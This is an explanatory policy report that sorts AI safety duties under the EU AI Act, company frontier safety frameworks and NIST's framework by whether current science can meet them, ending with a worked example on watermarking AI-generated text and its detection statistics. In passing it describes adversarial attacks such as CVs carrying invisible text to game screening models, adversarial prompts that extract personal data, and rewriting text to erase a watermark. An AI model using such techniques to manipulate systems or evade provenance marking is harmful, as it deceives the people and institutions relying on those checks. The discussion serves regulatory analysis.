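# Sorting AI safety obligations by whether the science to meet them exists

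## The laws and policies that set AI safety duties

AI safety duties are what laws, company policies and public frameworks require of people who build or use artificial intelligence, such as testing a model before release, keeping records of what it does, labelling machine-made images and protecting a system against attack. Most of the duties under discussion today come from the European Union's AI Act, the safety frameworks that leading AI companies write for themselves, and the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Engineers know how to carry out only some of these duties.

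EU law classes software that sorts job applications as high-risk. Article 15 of the AI Act, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 15*, requires a company that sells such software to build it to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to maintain that level throughout the software's life. The summary in the European Commission's *Article 15* lists adversarial examples among the attacks to guard against. These are inputs altered to make the model get them wrong, such as a CV with a line of invisible text meant to raise its ranking. Nobody has a general method for making a model resist all such inputs, or an agreed measure of how well a given model resists them. The legislators knew that methods of measurement were unfinished, since paragraph 2 of the article obliges the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. Nolte, Rateike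 and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identified legal shortcomings in this article and in the parallel provisions for general-purpose models.

The state of the science determines how serious such a gap is. A duty is achievable now if existing methods allow a competent organisation to meet it and an outsider to check it. It is achievable with research if partial methods exist and an identifiable research programme could plausibly make them sufficient. It is likely infeasible if meeting it as worded would mean overcoming a proved limit or a long record of failed attempts, with no known way round.

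Lawmakers sometimes deliberately set requirements that existing technology cannot meet, in order to make industry develop the technology needed to comply. Such a requirement is called a technology-forcing standard.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, it bans nine practices, including social scoring, and regulates other AI systems more strictly the more risk they pose. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, as EUbusiness reported in *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The maximum fine for most breaches is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Four groups of provisions contain most of the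 duties relevant to this report. The dates in the table come from the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

| Provisions | Who must comply | What they must do | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles 9 to 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Manage risks, govern training data, write technical documentation, log events, inform users, allow for human oversight, achieve accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | December 2027 or August 2028 |
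| Article 50 | Providers and users of systems that talk to people or generate content | Tell people that they are dealing with AI, mark generated content, disclose deepfakes | August 2026, with a few months' grace for marking by older systems |
| Article 53 | Providers of general-purpose models | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content | August 2025 |
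| Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | August 2025 |

An AI system can be high-risk either because it is a safety component of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a surgical robot, or because it serves a listed sensitive purpose, such as hiring, exam scoring or deciding who gets a loan. An amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), narrowed the first category, so software that only assists the user, improves performance or adds convenience no longer counts as a safety component. It also postponed the high-risk rules to the dates in the table.

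The EU AI Act classifies general-purpose models largely by the compute used to train them. *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, by the law firm Steptoe, explains that the EU's AI Office considers a model general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that a model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models and that it therefore carries systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as carrying systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Training compute is a rough proxy for danger, but developers can calculate it, so they can tell which rules apply without having to predict what the model might do.

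### Harmonised standards and the Code of Practice

A phrase such as "appropriate level" is too vague for an engineer to build to. In EU product law, harmonised standards supply the missing detail. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the subject describes the process. The Commission sends a request to the European standards bodies, in this case CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee of experts from industry, research and civil society drafts the text. After the standard is published, the Commission checks it against the Act. If it matches, the Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal, with an annex that maps each legal requirement to a clause.

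Once a standard is listed, providers that follow it gain a presumption of conformity. An authority that doubts such a provider's compliance must prove a breach, whereas without the presumption the provider would have to show that it complies. The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* limits the presumption to the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 that a listed standard covers.

In May 2023 the Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including data quality, logging, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity. CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline in April 2025 and an extended one in August. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional shortcut they adopted that October. If national members respond well to a draft during consultation, the bodies skip the final vote and leave any comments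 for the next version.

By late October 2026, the Official Journal listed one harmonised standard for the AI Act, EN 18286 on quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its legal effect to 14 October. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), the standard mainly supports Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have documented procedures for developing and maintaining them. In July, a list from Luxembourg's standards authority, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), still showed the standards on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, bias, datasets and cybersecurity as drafts. The cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), had gone out for consultation only in May.

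The order in which these standards arrive is an unreliable guide to the state of the science. It partly fits, since auditors have inspected quality management systems in other industries for decades, whereas the writers of a robustness standard have to decide what counts as robust. But standards committees are slow for many reasons, and the logging standard is also late even though logging is technically simple. Nor does a finished standard prove that the underlying problem is solved. StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management* summarises the draft standard on risk management as requiring each provider to establish its own objective criteria for acceptable risk. A provider could therefore comply fully even though no one has settled how much risk is too much.

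General-purpose models have no harmonised standards, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. It points providers to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary July 2025 document that independent experts drafted and the Commission endorsed. Two chapters, on transparency and copyright, detail the duties in Article 53. The third, on safety and security, details the duties in Article 55 for the most capable models, and its signatories must write a Safety and Security Framework that sets out how they manage systemic risk.

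Much of the chapter concerns how a company is organised. Under Commitment 8, for example, signatories assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) deals only with how to interpret that commitment, and draws on practice in other safety-critical industries.

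Signing the Code does not give a provider a presumption of conformity, because the Act reserves that for harmonised standards. Unlike the Code, a harmonised standard has gone through a formal request, the European standards bodies and a Commission legal act that lists it. A signatory can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, but an authority does not have to assume that the signatory complies. No available document yet shifts the burden of proof for makers of the most capable models. Under Article 55, a provider that relies on neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

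### Frontier safety frameworks and the state laws behind them

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities are dangerous and what protections they call for. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, counts eleven other companies that have followed, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

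Under each framework, the company first names a capability threshold, such as the ability to give real help to someone building a biological weapon. It then tests whether any of its models has reached it. If one has, or if the company cannot rule it out, stronger protections apply. At Anthropic's threshold for chemical and biological weapons, these include limits on access, tighter security, and classifiers, which are smaller models that screen requests and answers.

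Each step assumes that a working method exists, and if none does, the company can rewrite the policy. The first version of Anthropic's policy called for tests that left a sixfold margin of scale before a model could become dangerous. A year later, in a review kept on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) reported that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that margin, and that existing techniques could not predict it with confidence. Anthropic noted the problem in the next version of the policy.

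Anthropic made a larger retreat in version 3.0, in February 2026. It removed the implied promise to pause development if it could not keep risks acceptably low, and it turned a commitment to protect its models against theft by states into a recommendation for the whole industry. The main reason it gave was that a developer that slows down alone may hand the lead to less careful ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, separately claimed that the very highest level of security is not possible at present. Only his claim concerns the state of the science, because it is about a protection that nobody can build rather than one that is too burdensome for a company to adopt alone. Williams and Freund at first disliked the rewrite but came to prefer it to promises that the company would not have kept. They also pointed out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

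Three American states have since made publishing a framework compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10^26 operations. They must write, publish and follow a framework or face civil penalties. The framework must explain how the developer defines its thresholds, assesses its models against them and reduces the risks, but the statute does not set the thresholds or specify how strong the protections must be. A developer may change its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

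New York's RAISE Act imposes a similar duty from 1 January 2027, also on developers with revenue above $500 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

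California can now penalise a developer for breaking a commitment it wrote itself, even one it had no reliable way of keeping. That gives developers a reason to word their published commitments modestly. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for its statutory obligations, separate from its more ambitious Responsible Scaling Policy.

### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for organisations of any size that build or use AI. The framework is voluntary, and NIST does not certify compliance and cannot fine anyone for ignoring it. The framework's influence comes from contracts, company policies and other laws. For example, Texas's 2025 AI statute counts substantial compliance with NIST's supplement on generative AI towards a legal defence.

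The framework groups its recommendations under four functions. "Govern" covers the policies, roles and habits of the organisation. "Map" means establishing what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. "Measure" means testing and tracking the risks found in that way, and "manage" means deciding which of them to treat and acting on the decision. The measuring is done against seven characteristics of trustworthy AI:

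- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

In July 2025 the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. Those deletions would not change its four functions.

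Several of the seven characteristics are as hard to establish as the robustness that Article 15 demands. Under the first heading of the framework's "measure" function, however, an organisation picks metrics for its most significant risks and documents the risks and characteristics it will not or cannot measure. It can do that today, whatever the state of the science, and an outsider can check that the document exists.

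## How to decide whether a duty can be met

Whether a developer can meet a duty depends on its exact wording and on the state of the relevant science at the time. The sorting procedure covers both in six steps.

1. Split the article into single duties.
2. Mark each one as a process duty, which requires an activity such as testing or keeping records, or an outcome duty, which requires a result such as a system that resists attack.
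3. Read the qualifiers, such as "appropriate" or "to the best extent possible".
4. Ask whether anyone has done it on a comparable system, whether an outsider can check it, and whether it holds against someone trying to defeat it.
5. Look for an impossibility result, meaning a mathematical proof that no method can reach the goal under stated assumptions, and test whether those assumptions fit the duty.
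6. Record the class, the date, the confidence and the evidence that would change the verdict.

### Splitting an article into duties

Article 15 of the AI Act contains several duties, and a single verdict on whether they can be met would be wrong about some of them. The provider must state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used, in the instructions for use. It must make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and also resilient to outsiders who try to alter its outputs. If the system keeps learning after sale, the provider must limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs return as new training data. Stating an accuracy figure takes a test set and some arithmetic, but nobody knows how to stop every attempt to alter a system's outputs, such as a CV written to manipulate screening software.

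*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) groups the Act's high-risk rules under eleven headings, splits each heading into smaller requirements and attaches checks to them. Each check is either a control, which looks at procedures, documents and safeguards, or a test, which measures how the system behaves.

Controls correspond only roughly to process duties, and tests to outcome duties. For resistance to attack, Buscemi and colleagues list one check, that the provider has carried out adversarial testing to find vulnerabilities. They class it as a test, but a provider could pass it even if every attack on its system succeeded. All seven of their checks on human oversight are controls. One confirms that an operator can take over at any time, but none measures whether operators notice the system's mistakes.

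An assessor should classify a duty by the verb in the law, not by the available checks. "Test the system against attack" is a process duty, and a firm fulfils it by testing, however badly the system does. "Be resilient against attack" is an outcome duty, which testing alone does not fulfil. People who write checklists tend to replace a hard outcome with an easier process, so an assessor who sorts the checklist instead of the law will call the duty achievable when only the easier process is achievable.

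### Reading the qualifiers

Legislators rarely demand a result without softening it. The AI Act has at least five phrases that do so, and they work differently.

| Wording | Effect on the duty |
|---|---|
| "appropriate level" (Article 15(1)) | The provider may weigh the system's purpose and risks, but someone still has to decide what level is enough |
| "to the best extent possible" (Article 10(3)) | The provider must make the effort and may fall short of the result |
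| "technically feasible" (Article 9(5)) | The limits of technology excuse a shortfall; the phrase does not mention cost |
| "reasonably foreseeable misuse" (Article 9(2)) | The provider may leave out misuse that nobody could have expected |
| "generally acknowledged state of the art" (Article 8(1)) | The provider must keep up with accepted methods, so the duty tightens as they improve |

A few such words changed the class of the Act's rule on data quality. In the Commission's 2021 proposal, Article 10(3) required data sets for training, validation and testing to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". That duty was likely infeasible as worded, because a hiring firm would have had to verify every record of every past applicant, and some records cannot be verified. For example, if a recruiter marked a candidate as unsuitable in 2019, no document can show whether the recruiter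 was right.

The European Parliament's 2023 negotiating position would have required data to be "appropriately vetted for errors", which is a process rather than an outcome. The final text still requires an outcome but qualifies it. Data must be representative enough, and it must contain no errors and lack nothing that the system's purpose calls for, but only "to the best extent possible". A provider can now comply by searching for errors with the available methods and correcting what it finds, and an inspector can examine that work. This change in wording moved the part of the duty about errors from likely infeasible to achievable now, without any advance in data science.

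People may keep citing a judgment about whether a duty can be met after the duty's wording has changed. In 2024 Bill Marino, a doctoral student in computer science at Cambridge, published a list of places where the Act requires more than the technology can do. The list includes Article 10's "arguably-unattainable" requirement to remove errors, but the two works it cites in support date from 2021 and 2022, before the legislators agreed on the final text.

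The state-of-the-art clause applies more widely than the other four qualifiers, because Article 8(1) attaches it to all the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. Article 55 similarly requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". A duty that requires only the best accepted methods is seldom infeasible, since those methods already exist. The standard also rises as research advances, without any amendment, so a provider that uses the best accepted defence in 2026 may breach the same duty in 2029 by still using it. Providers need not adopt a technique that one laboratory published last month, because the clause covers only the "generally acknowledged" state of the art.

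A clause that ties a duty to the state of the art makes compliance possible, but it does not make the system safe. If the best methods are weak, a fully compliant system has weak protection. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, noted that no evaluation existed for a wide range of risks, so for those risks Article 55 had no state of the art to refer to. Someone also has to determine what the state of the art is. Harmonised standards are supposed to do that for high-risk systems, but until the Commission lists them, providers and authorities have no agreed text to settle disagreements.

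NIST's framework deals with missing methods more openly. Under MEASURE 1.1, an organisation documents the risks it will not or cannot measure. In MEASURE 3.2, NIST advises organisations to consider ways of tracking risks that are difficult to assess with current techniques or that have no metric yet. For example, a company cannot measure how years of chatbot use affect people's judgement, but it can collect complaints, interview users and pay outsiders to report faults.

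Both provisions are process duties, so they don't guarantee any level of protection. A company can list a grave risk as unmeasurable and release the product anyway, and under MEASURE 3.2 it only has to consider tracking that risk. The list is still valuable to an assessor because it records which risks the company believes its own methods can't measure.

### Checking a duty against practice

Once the wording is clear, the assessor looks for precedents on a system of similar size in a similar setting. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of traffic data collected for self-driving cars in one city. The data might suit a similar city, but nobody could say which statistics would show that the two cities are similar enough.

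Whether a duty can be met also depends on access to the model. Many firms build products on a closed model that they reach only through an online interface. Marino pointed out that such a firm cannot inspect the model or its training data, or directly verify any documentation the developer supplies. A check that is routine for the developer may therefore be impossible for the firm that has the legal duty. Researchers are working on zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that could let a developer prove a statement about a model, such as its accuracy, without revealing the model. A partial method like this would put the firm's duty in the "achievable with research" class.

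An outsider must also be able to check the result. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission when a model meets the training threshold of 10^25 operations. Reuel and colleagues observed that developers can do this, but that no method existed to verify whether someone is training a large model. Notification and detection therefore need separate verdicts. Notification is achievable now for developers who come forward, because they can calculate the figure and an authority can compare it with their records. Finding undeclared training runs would require new tools, such as chips that report or limit their computations, so it is at best achievable with research.

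Some methods stop working when somebody has a reason to defeat them. Language models that guard personal information in ordinary use have revealed it in response to adversarial prompts, and Reuel and colleagues found no robust protection against this. Shen and colleagues warned that an adversary can game a given set of monitoring metrics. The adversary may be the regulated firm itself. Keeping a log is technically simple, but a firm that fears a fine has a motive to edit it. If a logging duty has to work on dishonest firms, it requires tamper-evident storage, which engineers know how to build. If nobody stands to gain from defeating a measure, the assessor doesn't need to ask whether it would withstand an adversary.

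A duty that passes all these checks is achievable now. If a method exists but works only on smaller systems, has convinced only its developer or fails under attack, the duty is achievable with research, provided the assessor can name specific research, such as "chips that report training runs" rather than "progress in AI safety". Defences against inputs designed to make a model err come close to the record of failure that makes a duty likely infeasible. Marino cited work that described such attacks as undefeated after a decade of study. A legal duty to resist all of them would therefore be likely infeasible, but Article 15 is qualified and does not require this.

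### Impossibility results

A proof of impossibility is stronger evidence than a record of failed attempts, because no later invention can overturn it. But each proof holds only under its assumptions, so assessors can easily misapply it.

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every possible computer program, whether the program will ever stop. The same is true of whether a program will crash, so no one could meet a legal duty to build a tool that certifies every crash-free program and rejects the rest. The proof rules out only a universal method, so a duty to show that one particular program does not crash may still be possible to meet.

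Fairness provides an example closer to AI law. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, cite a 2017 proof by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan that certain definitions of fairness exclude one another. Suppose a lender's model scores each applicant's chance of repaying a loan, and a regulator sets three conditions:

- Scores are accurate within each group, so that among people with a score of 0.7, 70% repay.
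- People who will repay have the same average score, *y*, in every group.
- People who will not repay have the same average score, *x*, in every group.

If a share *p* of a group repays, the first condition makes the group's average score equal to *p*. That average also combines the scores of those who repay and those who do not:

*p·y* + (1 − *p*)·*x* = *p*, which gives *x* = (1 − *y*) · *p* / (1 − *p*).

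If *p* differs between two groups, the same *x* and *y* can satisfy the equation for both only when *y* is 1 and *x* is 0. The model would then have to predict every repayment correctly.

A law that imposed all three conditions on an imperfect model would be impossible to obey whenever the groups differ. Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers to examine their data for possible biases and take appropriate measures against them, but it prescribes none of the three conditions. The proof does not make that duty infeasible, but the provider or the authority will still have to choose among the conditions, however much research is done.

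### Obstacles other than missing science

Guha and colleagues distinguish technical feasibility, which is whether agreed engineering solutions exist, from institutional feasibility, which is whether the government can develop and enforce the rules. They describe three technical obstacles. The technology may not exist, experts may interpret a goal such as fairness in conflicting ways, or the available methods may advance one value while undermining another, as when privacy protections make discrimination harder to detect. A rule requiring every AI system to explain its predictions faces all three. Existing methods struggle with the most advanced systems, experts disagree about the methods, and requiring explanations can reduce accuracy.

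Ordinary research helps only when the technology is missing. A legislature can end a dispute over definitions by adopting one, and it can decide how much accuracy to give up for an explanation. A duty can look scientifically infeasible when the legislature has simply not made these decisions.

Other duties lack a standard or an assessor. Marino wrote that the rules on data governance, accuracy and robustness lack agreed technical standards. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) described the standards and legal frameworks for auditing AI as only partly ready for use at scale. Guha and colleagues wrote that no US agency was well placed to audit AI systems, and that it is notoriously difficult to ensure that outside auditors are independent and accurate.

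An assessor can ask whether the best-equipped laboratory in the field could do what the duty requires today and convince a rival laboratory that it had. If so, the science exists, and the missing part is a written standard, trained assessors or money, which governments can supply. The duty is achievable now, though legislators may need to delay its start. If even that laboratory would fail, as it would with robustness, writing a standard will not make the duty achievable.

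The assessor can use the same question to identify measures that no single firm can afford unless its competitors adopt them too. If the methods for such a measure exist, the assessor counts it as achievable now and records competition between firms as the obstacle.

### Earlier sortings

At least three groups of researchers have compared AI rules with the available technology, each with a different method.

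Shen and colleagues examined two checklists for governments that buy AI systems, the World Economic Forum's AI Procurement in a Box and Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making. They grouped the technical criteria into seven research topics, including data checks, monitoring, explanation and privacy. Within each topic, they distinguished between what experts know how to do, what needs further AI research, and what needs other disciplines. They assumed enough qualified reviewers would be available, so the shortage of reviewers did not affect this sorting.

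Shen and colleagues place duties on the same topic in different categories. An engineer who has a metric can easily set an alarm for abnormal values, but monitoring many metrics at once produces false alarms that can overwhelm staff. Tools can measure how often a data set's labelers disagree, but not what a given level of disagreement implies for a self-driving car trained on the data. Other disciplines are needed when a technical check cannot reveal the problem. They mention healthcare algorithms that predicted costs without bias, but whose users treated cost as a measure of illness. Minority patients had less access to care and therefore cost less, so the algorithms could understate how ill they were. Needing other disciplines does not make a duty likely infeasible, since doctors and lawyers may be able to settle such a question quickly.

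Reuel and colleagues compared passages from the AI Act, two US documents and two Chinese regulations with the state of research on data, computing power, models and outputs. They found that many of the necessary tools were underdeveloped or absent. There was no accepted framework for turning fairness into a technical requirement. Even for risks that had evaluations, it was uncertain whether these measured the right thing. Ideas for discouraging leaks of model weights, such as a watermark that would let investigators trace a leaked copy, were not ready for use. The paper is good evidence that particular gaps existed in 2024. But Reuel and colleagues were looking for gaps and arguing for more technical research and more technical staff in government, so the paper cannot show what share of all duties could not be met.

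Guha and colleagues assessed whole regulatory regimes in the United States and found obstacles in each.

| Regime | Technical obstacle | Institutional obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Some of the information may be impossible to collect | Agencies need the expertise to identify and verify what matters |
| Registration | The criteria may not track risk | Large volume, evasion, coordination between agencies |
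| Licensing | Standards that suit every application are hard to define | Supervision and enforcement |
| Auditing | Uniform and workable criteria are hard to find | Keeping auditors independent |

Stanford HAI's *AI Regulatory Alignment* (2023), an earlier policy brief on the same work, estimated that the agency, eligibility criteria and evaluation standards needed for licensing would take months or years to establish. Much of that time would go into building institutions. Judging a regime as a whole also hides differences between its duties. A disclosure law may require a developer to give its name and address and to explain why its model gives particular answers, and only the explanation raises a scientific problem.

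Political changes have since made much of the American material out of date. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that Reuel and colleagues analysed. According to the Hoover Institution, an order of June 2026 created a voluntary framework for leading developers to share models with federal evaluators, and it includes a provision that it must not be read as authorising mandatory licensing. Illinois, by contrast, will require annual audits of large developers from 2028, so uniform audit criteria, which do not yet exist, will be needed by then.

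A government can evidently register its AI systems with existing methods, since Canada's federal government already does. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems in that public register. The entries describe tools, developers, technical capabilities and efficiency gains, but leave out much about officials' discretion and about uncertainty. How much the public learns depends on what information the form requires.

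### Recording a verdict before it expires

Scientific progress can overturn a verdict as quickly as politics can. This happened within a year in formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a program has a stated property and a computer checks the proof. Its best-known success was the 2009 verification of seL4, the core of an operating system, which took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). Suppose a law in 2023 had required proof that widely used software libraries cannot crash. An assessor would have found a method that worked but took more labor than almost any project could supply, and would reasonably have called the duty achievable with research, specifically research on automating proof writing.

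In *Prediction* (December 2025), Kleppmann forecast that AI would make formal verification mainstream. He argued that language models suit the task because their mistakes do little harm, since the proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the model tries again. Ten months later, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that its model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

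Anthropic and its partner Theorem started from fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of varied inputs to see whether it breaks. They restated the expected result of each test as a property of the compiled program. Claude then wrote proofs of these properties, and the proof checker Rocq verified them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. Each proof covers every input under 64 megabytes, not just those someone has tried in a fuzz test.

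The comparison with seL4 somewhat overstates what the new method achieved. The seL4 team proved that their kernel does what its specification says, which is a stronger property than not crashing. Claude's proofs also apply only to 239 specified entry points, and to single-threaded programs on a modelled RISC-V processor, a less common design than the x86 chips in most servers and desktop computers. EconoTimes adds that Claude patched bugs during the work and could not prove some targets. But eight days later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) went beyond some of these limits with a machine-checked proof covering the behaviour of an entire x86 program running on Linux.

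The hypothetical duty to prove libraries crash-free has therefore become achievable for many libraries, within those limits. Duties that lack a precise specification are no easier to meet than before. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), writing for a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that now that proofs are easier to produce, the bottleneck is deciding what to prove. A hiring firm could now ask for a proof that the component that opens CV files never crashes, but not for a proof that the model ranks applicants properly, because nobody has defined proper ranking mathematically. Claude's proofs concern conventional code, so they do not change the verdict on manipulated CVs.

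Verdicts can also worsen, as happened with the safety margin that Anthropic's first policy required of its tests.

A record should therefore let a later reader see what to check again. For the duty in Article 15(5) to make hiring software resilient to manipulated CVs, it might contain the following:

- **Class:** achievable with research as qualified; likely infeasible if an authority ignored the qualifiers and required resistance to every attack.
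- **Date and text:** December 2026, final text of the Act.
- **Confidence:** moderate for the qualified duty, high for the unqualified one.
- **Obstacle:** no agreed measure of resistance, and no defence that holds against determined attackers.
- **Evidence that would change it:** a defence that survives a year of open attack by outsiders, or a validated benchmark that lets an inspector tell an adequate system from an inadequate one.

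## A worked example: marking AI-generated content

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark the images, audio, video and text their systems produce, so that software can recognise the content as artificial. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. An EU amending regulation gave systems already on the market until 2 December, and that grace period has now ended (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

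Most AI-generated content is easy to mark, but preventing someone from deliberately removing the mark may be impossible. The article covers both tasks, so it needs more than one verdict.

### The wording of the duty

Article 50(2) contains six duties. Providers must mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial, and their techniques must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". All six are outcome duties because the article requires providers to "ensure" them.

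Two European Commission documents interpret these words. The *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means. Providers can sign the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) to help demonstrate compliance. Those that do not sign should compare their own measures with the code's and explain how theirs meet the law.

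| Quality | Meaning in the guidelines | What signatories of the code must do |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | People can use the mark to tell the system's output from other content | Give detection results that people can access and understand |
| Reliable | Detection is accurate on unaltered content | Measure error rates on varied samples, both marked and unmarked |
| Robust | Detection stays accurate after common alterations and attacks | Withstand ordinary processing, and assess resistance to attacks |
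| Interoperable | Detection works across providers and techniques | Use open metadata standards now, and link up watermark detectors by 2 February 2027 |

The code sets no maximum error rate. Until recognised benchmarks exist, signatories test their marks against their own benchmarks, so an inspector can check that a provider ran tests but has no agreed score for judging the results.

Two qualifiers limit how far providers must achieve the four qualities. Under the guidelines, technical feasibility does not depend on a provider's resources, but no provider has to use a technique that is undeveloped or not yet on the market. Providers may also take account of cost. The guidelines accept metadata alone for a car's navigation system, whose output never leaves the car. They exempt program code from the duty and treat spelling correction and translation as edits that need no mark.

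### Metadata, watermarks and detectors

For most content, the code requires two layers of marking because no single technique yet has all four qualities. One layer is signed metadata, a record attached to the file. The generator writes a statement that AI made the content, computes a short string (a hash) from the content, and signs both with a private key. Anyone can use the provider's public certificate to check that the provider signed the record and that the content has not changed since.

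Nobody can forge such a signature without the key, but anyone can delete the record, and a screenshot of an image doesn't include it. IPTC (2026), a standards body for news metadata, points out that the code therefore requires signatories to prohibit users from removing metadata. A valid record shows that content is artificial, but content without one may or may not be.

The other layer is a watermark, an imperceptible pattern in the content. For images, developers typically train two neural networks together. One hides a string of bits in tiny changes spread across the pixels, and the other reads the string back. During training, the developers crop, compress and recolour the marked images before the second network reads them, so that the networks learn patterns that survive such changes. A detector later compares the bits it recovers from an image with the provider's string, and enough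 matches indicate a watermark.

Plain text on a web page or in a chat cannot carry metadata, so the code requires only a watermark there, and only if the text has at least 200 tokens (about 150 English words). The watermark has to be in the choice of words. Claude's watermark uses a secret key to influence that choice wherever several continuations would be equally natural, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic explains how Claude's new text watermark works, flags its limitations*.

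Critics object that any influence on word choice must make the writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, answers that quality suffers only in very short texts, as reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026). An earlier experiment supports her. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) compared users' ratings of marked and unmarked answers across nearly 20 million responses from Google's Gemini and found no meaningful difference.

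After-the-fact detectors, which the code calls forensic, need no mark. Developers train a classifier on human-written and machine-made examples, and the classifier scores new content by how closely it resembles each kind. This is the only technique that could catch content from a provider that marks nothing, but it is also the least accurate. OpenAI's own text classifier, released in January 2023, recognised 26% of machine-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing, and the company withdrew it that July. Newer detectors do better, but in June 2026 the code's drafters still judged forensic detection too immature to meet the article's requirements and made it optional.

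### Testing a text for a watermark

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known text watermark. Before the model picks each word, a secret key and the preceding word determine a random split of the vocabulary into a favoured list and the rest. The model then slightly raises the probability of the favoured words, so it picks them more often when several words fit but still uses the only suitable word when there is just one.

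A detector that holds the key can rebuild the list for every position and count how many words are on it. It does not need the model or the prompt. Let *T* be the number of words, *γ* the share of the vocabulary on the favoured list, and *g* the number of favoured words found. Unmarked text should contain about *γT* favoured words, and the test measures how far the count exceeds that, in standard deviations:

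*z* = (*g* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*))

If a list covers half the vocabulary, chance alone would put about 100 words of a 200-word text on it, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.07. If the detector finds 140, *z* is 40 / 7.07, or about 5.7. Fewer than one unmarked text in 100 million would score that high. If someone then rewrites the text and the count falls to 110, *z* drops to about 1.4. Roughly one unmarked text in twelve would score that high by chance, so the detector can no longer distinguish the rewritten text from an unmarked one.

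For a given share of favoured words, *z* grows with the square root of the number of words. At the same 70% share, a 50-word text scores only 2.8. The rewritten text, with a 55% share, would also score 2.8 if it were 800 words long. This is why the code exempts very short text, and why a long report can keep a detectable mark through editing that would erase it from an email.

The provider has to decide which score counts as a detection. A threshold of about 2.3 gives a false alarm rate of 1%. If a university tested 10,000 honest essays and 400 machine-written ones, it would wrongly flag about 100 of the honest essays. If it also caught 300 of the machine-written ones, about a quarter of the 400 students it accused would be innocent. With a threshold of 4, fewer than one in 10,000 human-written texts would be wrongly flagged, but a 200-word text would need 129 favoured words instead of 117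 to count as a detection, so more edited machine text would go undetected.

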